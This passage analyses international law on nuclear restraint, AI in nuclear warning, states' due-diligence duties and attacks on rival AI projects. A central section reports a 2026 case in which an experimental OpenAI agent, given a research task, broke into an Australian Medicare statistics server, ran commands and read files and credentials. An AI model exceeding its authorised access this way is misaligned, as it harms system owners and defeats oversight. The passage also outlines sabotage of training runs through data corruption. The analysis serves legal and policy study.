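An unwritten norm may restrain leaders even when they have no legal duty to follow it. The best-studied possible example is that no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald uses archives and interviews to trace American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She argues that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain the restraint, because North Vietnam and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. In March 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" on atomic weapons, which they evidently saw as an obstacle. Tannenwald finds that by the Vietnam War, officials mostly treated nuclear use as wrong in itself.

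American leaders also had practical reasons not to use nuclear weapons in these cases. Planners had few suitable targets in Vietnam and worried about Chinese or Soviet intervention. Before the Gulf War, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Colin Powell, had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and learned that seriously damaging a single dispersed division would take a considerable number of weapons. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), T. V. Paul calls non-use a tradition, which he argues leaders keep partly to protect their reputations and could abandon more easily than a taboo.

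Survey experiments can vary the military advantage of nuclear weapons while holding other things constant. In "Atomic Aversion", Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) gave about 760 Americans a mock news report that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a remote part of Syria. The president could attack the site with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either strike would kill about 1,000 civilians. The nuclear strike always had a 90% chance of success. When the conventional strike had the same chance, about 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike had a 45% chance, about 51% did. Many of those who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that others might follow against the United States or its allies.

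Sagan and Valentino used a higher-stakes scenario in "Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran" (2017). Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. Respondents could choose to continue the ground war, in which 20,000 more American soldiers would die, or to shock Iran into surrender by bombing the city of Mashhad.

| Attack on Mashhad | Iranian civilians killed | Share preferring the attack |
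|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 56% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 48% |
| Conventional | 100,000 | 67% |

The 11-point difference between the two attacks that kill 100,000 people suggests that some respondents objected to the nuclear weapon itself. But most were willing to have the city destroyed, and the much higher death toll had little effect on their answers. At either death toll, about 59% said they would approve if the president ordered the nuclear attack.

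Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in "The Stopping Power of Norms" (2020) and found that people were less willing to bomb the city when the survey prompted them to think about ethics or law. Reid Pauly (2018) studied records of Cold War-era American war games, in which officials and experts played the leaders, and found that the players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the public in the surveys. Both studies limit what the experiments show about presidents, who don't decide alone after reading one news story. They also suggest that restraint depends on a process in which someone raises objections, which a leader with only minutes to respond to a warning may not have.

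The human-control pledge has had no comparable test, because governments have had little reason to break it. No leader is known to want a machine to make the decision. The Soviet Union came closest in the 1980s, when it built Perimeter, a system for sending launch orders if an American strike had killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. Press and his colleagues found that public aversion to nuclear use weakens when the weapons offer an advantage. The pledge may similarly weaken if a government comes to believe that only automation can guarantee retaliation.

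### AI in warning and advice

The Lima statement leaves governments free to use AI in every step before the decision to use nuclear weapons. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, reproduces a comparison of American, Chinese and Russian sources by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network. Sources from all three countries describe AI as useful for early warning, advising commanders and targeting, and some Russian sources also favor using it to plan retaliation. ORF acknowledges that better warning systems could prevent an accidental launch.

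The danger is that a person may formally decide but have no independent basis for disagreeing with the machine. Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. The probability that an alarm is real is

P(attack | alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the chance of an attack that day, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If p is one in a million, only about 1% of alarms are real. If p rises to one in a thousand during a crisis, about 91% are. The right response to the same alarm therefore depends on p, which somebody has to judge from evidence outside the warning system. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. If AI had also prepared his intelligence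 briefings, he might have had less reason to doubt the satellites.

Nobody knows these rates well for an AI system, because the kind of nuclear attack it must recognise has never happened. RSIS points out that training data are scarce, that a system that does well in simulations may fail in real operations, and that an enemy could secretly corrupt the data. Faster warnings could also leave less time for diplomacy. Britain, France and the United States have promised human involvement in actions "critical to informing" a decision, which should cover some of these uses, but they have not said which actions are critical. The General Assembly did not define human control or oversight either.

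Other states also have no way to check whether humans control a nuclear-armed state's weapons. Under New START, Russian inspectors could count the warheads on an American missile, but no government lets a rival examine the software that warns of an attack or advises on the response. For now, other governments depend on the voluntary explanations that the Assembly requested from nuclear-armed states, none of which voted for the request.

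## The duty to prevent harm to other states

Even a government that has made no commitments about AI may owe other states due diligence, or reasonable care, under the no-harm rule of customary international law. No court has applied the rule to AI, so lawyers have to infer what it requires of a government that hosts a dangerous AI project by looking at cases about smoke, naval mines, a pulp mill and greenhouse gases.

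### Four cases

In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. Canada and the United States sent the dispute to a tribunal, which awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In its final award, in 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the injury was of "serious consequence" and the evidence was "clear and convincing". The tribunal let the smelter stay open but limited its emissions according to the season and the weather. The *Trail Smelter* case is limited as a precedent because Canada had agreed by treaty to pay for any damage the tribunal found, and because the tribunal borrowed much of its reasoning from disputes between American states.

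In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". In 1946 two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it watched the channel so closely that it must have known about them, and it had not warned the ships. The court added that controlling a territory does not prove that a state knows everything that happens there. But judges may infer knowledge from circumstances, because a foreign victim cannot easily collect evidence inside another country.

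In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised two mills on the river between them. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify the river's joint commission in time, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. It refused to order the one finished mill to close and held that its finding of a breach was a sufficient remedy. The court also explained that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them with "a certain level of vigilance" over public and private operators. If a project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must ensure that the project's environmental impact is assessed first, although each state decides what the assessment contains.

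In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court extended this reasoning from harm between neighbouring states to harm to the global climate (reprinted in United Nations 2025). The judges unanimously held that customary international law requires states to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. According to *A landmark climate verdict*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, states owe the duty to the international community as a whole. An advisory opinion is not binding, but governments and judges treat it as an authoritative account of the law.

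### How risk changes the standard

Due diligence is a duty to try, so a state that took every reasonable precaution has not broken the rule if harm occurs anyway. What counts as reasonable depends on how foreseeable the harm was and how bad it could be. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, addressed this in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm. They cover activities with a high probability of significant harm and also those with a low probability of disastrous harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a million people has the same expected toll as the certain loss of a thousand:

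expected harm = probability × severity

Courts demand more care as harm becomes more likely or more severe, though they don't do this calculation. In 2025 the International Court of Justice called the standard of care for climate change "stringent" because the threat was so serious. The Court also expects more of states with more money and expertise, which for AI means mainly the United States and China.

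The standard also rises with knowledge. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that measures that were once diligent enough may become inadequate as science advances. Where the evidence is incomplete, a state still breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". However, *Pulp Mills* held that a precautionary approach does not reverse the burden of proof. A state complaining about another's AI project would still have to show that the risk is plausible and the precautions inadequate, and it would probably have to do so without access to the laboratory.

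### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

A state is responsible for an act only if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission laid out the tests in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, and courts generally treat the main ones as customary international law.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, so a government would be responsible for a model that its own defence laboratory trained and released. Article 5 extends this to private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that runs a prison, but only while they are exercising that authority. If a statute empowered an AI company to decide visa applications, the state would probably be responsible for those decisions but not for the company's commercial research. Article 8 covers people who act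 on a state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The International Court of Justice reads "control" narrowly. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but had not had effective control of the operations in which they committed abuses, so the abuses were not acts of the United States. By the same reasoning, subsidies, military contracts and permission to build a data centre would not make a private laboratory's mistakes acts of the government. If the government ordered the laboratory to break into a rival's network, however, the break-in would be the government's act.

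A government can still be responsible for its own failure to supervise. When militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, the International Court of Justice did not attribute the initial seizure to Iran, but it held that Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy by doing nothing to stop the militants. For AI, the corresponding breach would be a regulator's failure to set rules, enforce them or act on a warning.

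### The breach of the Medicare portal

We can apply these tests to a cyber incident from 2026. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. In *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, Gibson (2026) quotes the company as saying it had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. Early on 19 June, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, the model turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server, then read internal files and source code and wrote files of its own.

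The harm was probably too small to break the no-harm rule. The portal held aggregate statistics, and investigators found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). The tribunals in *Trail Smelter* and *Pulp Mills* both looked for significant damage, though Australia could argue that an intrusion into a government server is serious in itself.

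The United States had authority over OpenAI, which has its headquarters in San Francisco, and could have required the company to isolate experimental agents from the internet, wherever their servers were. This authority satisfies the requirement of control, but it does not make the agent's conduct attributable to the United States under Article 8, since nothing suggests that the government directed the research.

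Knowledge is harder to establish, because there is no public evidence that American officials knew about the breach in June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI itself found it only later, by 12 August, in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Australia would therefore have to argue that Washington should have foreseen such incidents. That argument became much stronger in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic revealed that its own agents had compromised at least three organisations, as Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. A government that did nothing after July would find it difficult to argue that the next breach was unforeseeable.

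Reasonable measures existed. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments, giving its models stored copies of web pages instead, and says its current monitoring would have detected the agent's activity and alerted staff. But international law would apply to the American government's precautions rather than the company's. Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, which fits a human hacker better than a company whose agent exceeded its task. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report some critical incidents to the state. These are mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic risks and models that deceive their developers, so this breach probably did not qualify. Australia could fairly argue that the United States had too few rules for autonomous agents, though few countries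 had better ones in June 2026.

OpenAI's warning was late and incomplete. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and about a month after discovering it. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), listed credentials among the material its model had retrieved. In that statement, OpenAI also said it should have handled its response better. According to Smalley and Greig, it had waited because it wanted to give Australia a full account.

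No international rule required OpenAI, as a company, to notify Australia, because the duty to warn falls on states. Under *Corfu Channel*, that duty depends on what the state knew, and the International Law Commission's articles on transboundary harm require a state to report an emergency "without delay". If the US government did not know about the breach, it could not have reported it. Australia's better argument is that due diligence requires a government to make companies report serious incidents to it, because otherwise it can avoid the duty to warn by remaining ignorant.

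If the United States had breached its duty, it would have to end any continuing breach and repair the damage, perhaps by paying for the forensic investigation. Australia would need to show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. Mondaq's *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change* quotes this test from the 2025 opinion. Australia could also ask for an apology or assurances that the breach would not happen again.

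Australia dealt with OpenAI and does not appear to have made a claim against the United States. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese protested to the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and announced a taskforce, a referral to a parliamentary committee and urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before the parliamentary inquiry in October, as Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate and recommended considering compulsory reporting with deadlines.

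In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. It is also considering a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The offence would hold companies to roughly the same duty of care that states have under international law. It is still unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law.

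### Whether the duty covers cyber operations and AI

Washington's first answer to an Australian claim would probably be that no such duty exists in cyberspace. The International Law Commission limited its articles on preventing transboundary harm to activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences", and stolen data may have none. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts involving computers, but they called this a voluntary norm. Governments have since published different views of the law:

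| Government | Year | Published position on due diligence in cyberspace |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2019 | A binding obligation |
| Israel | 2020 | Practice does not go beyond voluntary cooperation |
| Japan | 2021 | A binding obligation |
| United Kingdom | 2021 | Too little state practice to establish a specific customary rule |
| United States | 2021 | Has not found the practice and legal conviction needed for a general obligation |
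| Australia | 2021 | A state that knows of a wrongful act and can stop it "should" take reasonable steps |
| African Union | 2024 | A binding obligation |

Australia's position would not have helped it much against the United States. The position refers to internationally wrongful acts, which strictly speaking only states and international organisations can commit. An intrusion by a private company's agent, with no government behind it, may therefore fall outside the rule as Australia has described it.

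The sceptics rely on the ordinary test for custom. Antonio Coco and Talita Dias reply in a 2021 article, "'Cyber Due Diligence'", that existing protective duties apply to new technologies by default, without proof of a separate custom for computers. Their argument is persuasive for the *Corfu Channel* duty, which the court drew from general principles rather than from practice specific to mines. It also affects whether the United States can exempt itself as a persistent objector, because an objection made in 2021 is too late to escape a general rule that dates from 1949.

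The wider duty to look for risks in advance grew out of environmental law and is harder to extend beyond it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential guide to international law in cyberspace, mostly does not adopt this duty. Under the manual, a state must act against seriously harmful operations that it knows or should know about, but it does not have to monitor its networks or take general preventive measures. On this view, the United States would have had to stop the Medicare intrusion if it had known about it, but would not have had to regulate OpenAI beforehand.

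Catastrophic AI risks may fit the older rule better than the Medicare breach does, because a pathogen designed with AI, or an AI agent that shut down a neighbour's power grid, would have physical consequences. In "Confronting Catastrophic Risk" (2025), Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the threat of human extinction from AI, mainly on the basis of the precautionary principle. Foreseeability may be the easier part of their case. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, so their governments would find it hard to argue that they had no warning.

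But states still dispute whether customary international law requires precaution, and even a stringent duty of care does not specify what a government must do. One government could require tests and independent audits, another could halt the largest training runs, and both could plausibly claim to have been diligent. Judges might also be unable to find a breach until after a disaster. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs, and judges could treat AI catastrophes the same way. The duty to assess risks, which Uruguay's case helped to establish, is more useful here because a government can breach it before anyone is hurt.

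### Courts and diplomacy

The famous cases reached judges because both sides had consented. Canada and the United States created the *Trail Smelter* tribunal by treaty, Albania accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in a letter, and Argentina and Uruguay had a dispute clause in their river treaty. The United States announced in 1985, after Nicaragua had sued it, that it was withdrawing its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China is likely to appear there as a defendant without a treaty that sends AI disputes to the court. Australian courts could hear cases against OpenAI, but the United States would normally be immune from a suit over how it regulates its companies.

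The General Assembly could, by majority vote, ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change in 2023. The court could reject the American and British view that due diligence is not yet binding in cyberspace. It might also confirm that states owe the duty to everyone. According to Mondaq's explanation of the climate opinion, even a state that had suffered no harm could then demand that another stop its breach, but could not claim compensation for itself.

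A government can invoke the duty without going to court. It can ask what rules another state applies to its laboratories, request risk assessments and protest when a warning comes late. If it is confident that the other state has broken the law, it can respond with countermeasures, which are proportionate breaches of its own obligations towards that state, such as suspending a trade concession. Countermeasures may not involve force, and they are unlawful if the accusation is wrong.

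After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. No affected government sued the Soviet Union. Five months later, states adopted a convention that requires prompt notification of nuclear accidents with cross-border effects, and the Soviet Union joined it. Australia now plans to require similar reports directly from AI companies. Its standards would apply to every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). However, a laboratory with no Australian business could still breach an Australian server without having to report it there.

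## The ban on force and attacks on a rival's AI projects

A government that fears a rival's AI project may decide that protests and countermeasures are too slow and try to wreck the project. The UN Charter bans the most violent ways of doing this, and vaguer rules cover the rest. The closest precedents are attacks on nuclear programmes, which states have bombed or sabotaged several times since 1980.

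### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the leading states can already deter one another from seeking dominance through AI. They reason that a rival's superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks, would threaten a state's survival whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. The threatened state would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Because every government can expect this, none should start such a project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

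The attacks would escalate in steps. Spies would find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt its data or degrade a training run, so that the finished model performed worse than its makers expected. If that failed, the state could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre, though Hendrycks and colleagues think bombing is probably unnecessary. They consider defence impractical, because missiles can reach any data centre above ground and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build. They want governments to make the steps clear to one another in advance, build data centres far from cities, and use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections.

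*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats a regime of threatened sabotage as a possible default, and adds that the threat alone might lead countries to police themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in MAIM not needing lengthy treaty negotiations. They call the sabotage "preventive", but their chapter on deterrence does not discuss the UN Charter, which most governments say forbids preventive force.

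### What the Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state, with two exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". That right includes collective self-defence, in which a state defends another that has been attacked and asks for help. A state acting in self-defence must report its actions to the Council. The state using force bears the burden of justifying it (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

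The classic test of necessity comes from an incident in December 1837. A British force crossed from Canada into New York State, burned the steamer *Caroline*, which was supplying Canadian rebels, and killed an American. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

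Lawyers use the *Caroline* test to separate anticipatory self-defence, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive self-defence, against a danger that may develop later. The United States, Britain and some others accept anticipatory self-defence, while other governments insist that self-defence is lawful only once an attack has begun. Very few governments defend preventive force. According to *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, an analysis in the American online law journal Just Security, the US government has never adopted the preventive theory. Even in 2003, it justified invading Iraq by citing Iraq's breach of a ceasefire resolution.

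Some governments interpret "imminent attack" broadly. George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, said in 2017 that a state may act when an attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the victim would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. A government that wanted to bomb a rival's data centre could argue that this was its last chance, because nobody could stop a superintelligence once it was built. The government would still have to show that the rival was committed to attacking, not just that the rival would soon be able to.

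MAIM also depends on threats, which Article 2(4) bans too. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be. Nuclear deterrence can be defended under this rule, because each side threatens to retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a state would threaten to strike first, in response to a training run.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

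| Attack | Attacker's legal case | Other states' reaction | Effect on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq, 1981 | Self-defence | Unanimous condemnation by the Security Council | Reactor destroyed, secret programme expanded |
| Suspected reactor, Syria, 2007 | None | Almost no criticism | Syria does not appear to have rebuilt it |
| Stuxnet, Iran, found in 2010 | None | Little official reaction | About 1,000 centrifuges lost, enrichment continued |
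| Iran, June 2025 | Self-defence of Israel (US) | Many protests, few from Western allies | Enrichment plants destroyed or badly damaged |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Self-defence in a continuing conflict | Divided | More damage, inspectors still shut out |

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Israel argued that bombing it later would have spread radiation over the city. The Security Council called the raid a "clear violation" of the UN Charter, and the United States voted for the resolution. Just Security quotes the American position that "the military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" did not by itself justify force. That reasoning would apply equally well to a powerful AI model. But the resolution imposed no sanctions, and Israel never paid the redress the Council said Iraq was entitled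 to.

The raid may also have backfired. In a 2011 article, "Revisiting Osirak", the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded that the raid delayed Iraq's route to plutonium but strengthened Saddam Hussein's commitment to getting a bomb. Iraq moved the work into a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War.

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the Syrian desert. American intelligence officials later identified it as a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria denied this, so it had little reason to draw attention to the site, and Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018. Other governments therefore had no legal claim to answer. Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the building. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he refused because his intelligence agencies could not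 confirm a weapons programme, and without one he could not justify attacking a sovereign country. (He had already invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist.)

Stuxnet was a computer worm that changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant until they broke, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had built it, but neither government has confirmed this. The first *Tallinn Manual* (2013) reports that its experts agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed on whether it was an armed attack, which would have allowed Iran to respond in self-defence. Iran played down the damage and did not claim that it had suffered an armed attack.

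In June 2025 Israel wrote to the Security Council about its bombing campaign against Iran without expressly citing Article 51 of the UN Charter, as Just Security noted. The United States joined the campaign nine days after it began and claimed collective self-defence of Israel. American intelligence agencies had concluded that Iran was at least a year from a usable nuclear warhead and had not decided to build one. The 57 members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation called Israel's attack a "flagrant violation" of the Charter, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a German blog on international law.

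Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), the American ambassador called this "the latest stage" of a continuing armed conflict and listed Iranian misdeeds going back to 1979. This theory is convenient because if the war never stopped, nobody has to identify a new armed attack. Just Security objects that the American government had itself said the June 2025 war was over. Omani mediators also expected talks to continue the week after the attack, so it is difficult to claim that force was the only means left. These objections seem decisive, since the American theory would let two states that had once exchanged fire go on attacking each other indefinitely.

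After the military strikes on Iran, Canada and Australia supported the United States in "acting to prevent" an Iranian nuclear bomb, while Britain, France and Germany said they had not taken part, according to Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran*. China objected that the UN Security Council had not authorised the strikes, Middle East Eye reported.

The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 on ending the war, and the IAEA's director general expected inspections to go ahead (Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). By mid-November, Iran had still not let inspectors return to the bombed plants (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)). The bombing did far more damage than Stuxnet, but outsiders now know less about what is left. An attack on a data centre could have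 a similar result. It would destroy chips, but the researchers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of the model elsewhere.

### Spying and sabotage

No treaty generally forbids spying in peacetime, and governments spy on one another while punishing spying at home. Copying a rival's model or reading its engineers' messages would therefore probably not break international law by itself. However, France stated in 2019 that breaking into French computer systems can violate its sovereignty, whereas Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. In 2015 the United States and China promised not to steal trade secrets by computer to help their companies. This political commitment did not cover spying for national security, which is how either government would probably describe stealing a frontier model.

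The law is less clear about secretly ruining a training run. If hackers corrupt data without causing physical damage, most governments would hesitate to call it a use of force. It might still be unlawful intervention, which the International Court of Justice defined in the *Nicaragua* case as coercion over matters that a state may decide for itself, such as its economic system. Whether to develop AI is surely one of these matters. But if the victim mistakes the sabotage for a software bug, nobody has pressured it to change its decision. In 2022, Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, proposed a broader definition of coercion, under which depriving a state of control over such a matter can be enough. That definition would cover sabotage of a government project, but perhaps not of a private company's.

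A government that admitted breaking the rule could try to excuse the breach as a countermeasure. It would need to point to an earlier wrong by the other state, such as a failure to take due care over a dangerous project. Countermeasures are also meant to persuade the other state to comply with its obligations, which makes little sense if that state is not supposed to notice the sabotage.

A state can plead necessity even if the other state has done nothing wrong. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may break an obligation if this is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". An AI system about to escape human control might be such a peril. However, the plea fails if the state helped to create the danger, as a government racing to build the same technology arguably did. Necessity also cannot excuse breaking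 a peremptory norm, and lawyers generally consider the ban on aggression to be one. It might therefore excuse corrupting a rival's training run, but probably not bombing a data centre.

Governments generally judge a cyberattack that wrecks cooling equipment or a power station by its effects, as they would a bomb. The International Court of Justice allows self-defence only against the more serious uses of force, which it distinguishes by their "scale and effects". The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence, a position Koh stated for the State Department in 2012. This difference could make escalation under MAIM dangerous. A Chinese official might regard burnt-out pumps at a Texas data centre as a limited warning, while an American official might see them as legal grounds for a military response.

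### Data centres as military targets

A missile strike on a data centre would clearly be a use of force. Even if the attacker had a right to self-defence, the building would still have to be a lawful target under the law of armed conflict.

In the 2026 war, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, disrupting banking and food-delivery apps. A third centre, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls this the first documented case of a military deliberately targeting commercial data centres. SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group, cites reports that American and Israeli forces struck at least two data centres in Tehran, one reportedly linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

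A building is a military objective if it makes an "effective contribution to military action" and destroying it would bring a "definite military advantage". Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that the armed forces must use the particular building or plan to use it, so Amazon's contracts with the Pentagon are not enough on their own. There was no public evidence that the data centres Iran attacked met this condition, and the United States normally keeps its military data on its own territory or bases. Iranian state television said the aim of the attacks was to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy, but an attacker has to establish that role before attacking.

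Lawyers and other experts reached different conclusions. Just Security's contributors gave no final verdict because they did not know what the servers were running. The arms control researcher Vincent Boulanin told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. SMEX argues that data centres should never be lawful targets, which goes further than current law.

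A project to train a frontier model would often not qualify as a military objective. An unfinished model contributes nothing to current operations, so the attacker would have to show that the enemy's forces planned to use it, and a speculative advantage does not count. But if the same building also runs a military system, the United States and Israel would treat the whole building as a target and give no weight to the civilian servers inside, while the Red Cross would count damage to those servers when judging whether the harm was excessive. The American view therefore makes it easier for an enemy to justify bombing an American cloud centre that does some work for the Pentagon.

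Hendrycks and colleagues advise building data centers in remote places. This would protect people living nearby from an attack, but a distant hospital could still lose servers it relies on, and an attacker must take foreseeable deaths there into account.

### What the Security Council can order

The Security Council could authorise an attack on an AI project even if no armed attack had occurred. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once it finds that a situation threatens the peace (Article 39), it can order sanctions and other measures short of force (Article 41) or authorise force (Article 42). Its decisions bind all UN members. In 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, which the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit. It could likewise order a state to halt large training runs and order other states to stop selling that state chips.

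A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain from votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI, but it can veto Chapter VII measures against itself. The United States and China, the two leading AI states, can therefore each block any binding Council order to stop, whether it is directed at them or at a state they want to protect.

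In March 2026 the Council condemned Iran's attacks on neighbouring states by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting, without naming any, received only four votes (Mishra (2026), *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails*). In April, Gulf states wanted the Council to authorise "all necessary means", the UN's usual phrase for force, to keep ships moving through the Strait of Hormuz. They weakened the text to avoid a veto, according to Newsday, but Russia and China vetoed it anyway (UN News, *Security Council* (2026)). The Council had condemned Israel for bombing a reactor in 1981, but in 2026 it did not condemn the bombing for which Iran was retaliating.

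When a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend measures, though not order them, under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace.

### Whether the ban still restrains anyone

The law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*, describe a "momentous gap" between international lawyers, who broadly agree that the 2026 attack was illegal, and the many governments that reacted mildly or supported it. They suspect a deeper crisis in the law. Reactions to such attacks went from unanimous condemnation in 1981 to near silence in 2007 and open support from several allies in 2026, which gives their argument some support. If enough governments come to accept these strikes as lawful, customary law could eventually permit attacks on any technology that seems frightening enough, and advanced AI would be a likely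 target.

Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* replies that the United States and Israel never proposed a new rule. They stated no doctrine that other countries could use and sought no vote in the UN Security Council or General Assembly, so they appear to have wanted an exception for themselves. This is a good answer to the claim that the law has changed, since the United States would hardly accept that China could bomb an American laboratory on the same grounds. It does less to rebut the charge that powerful states ignore the law.

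The attacks that leaders declined to make, and the actions of other governments, are better evidence of restraint. Bush declined to attack in 2007, though his doubts about the intelligence may have mattered more than the law. According to Just Security, Spain and, at least at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the United States in 2026 to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal. The rule also affects how governments justify attacks. The United States presented its strikes on Iran as self-defence rather than claiming a right to destroy dangerous technology. No government offered a legal case for Stuxnet, but this may not have been because of the law, since secrecy has other uses, such as making it easier for the victim not to retaliate.

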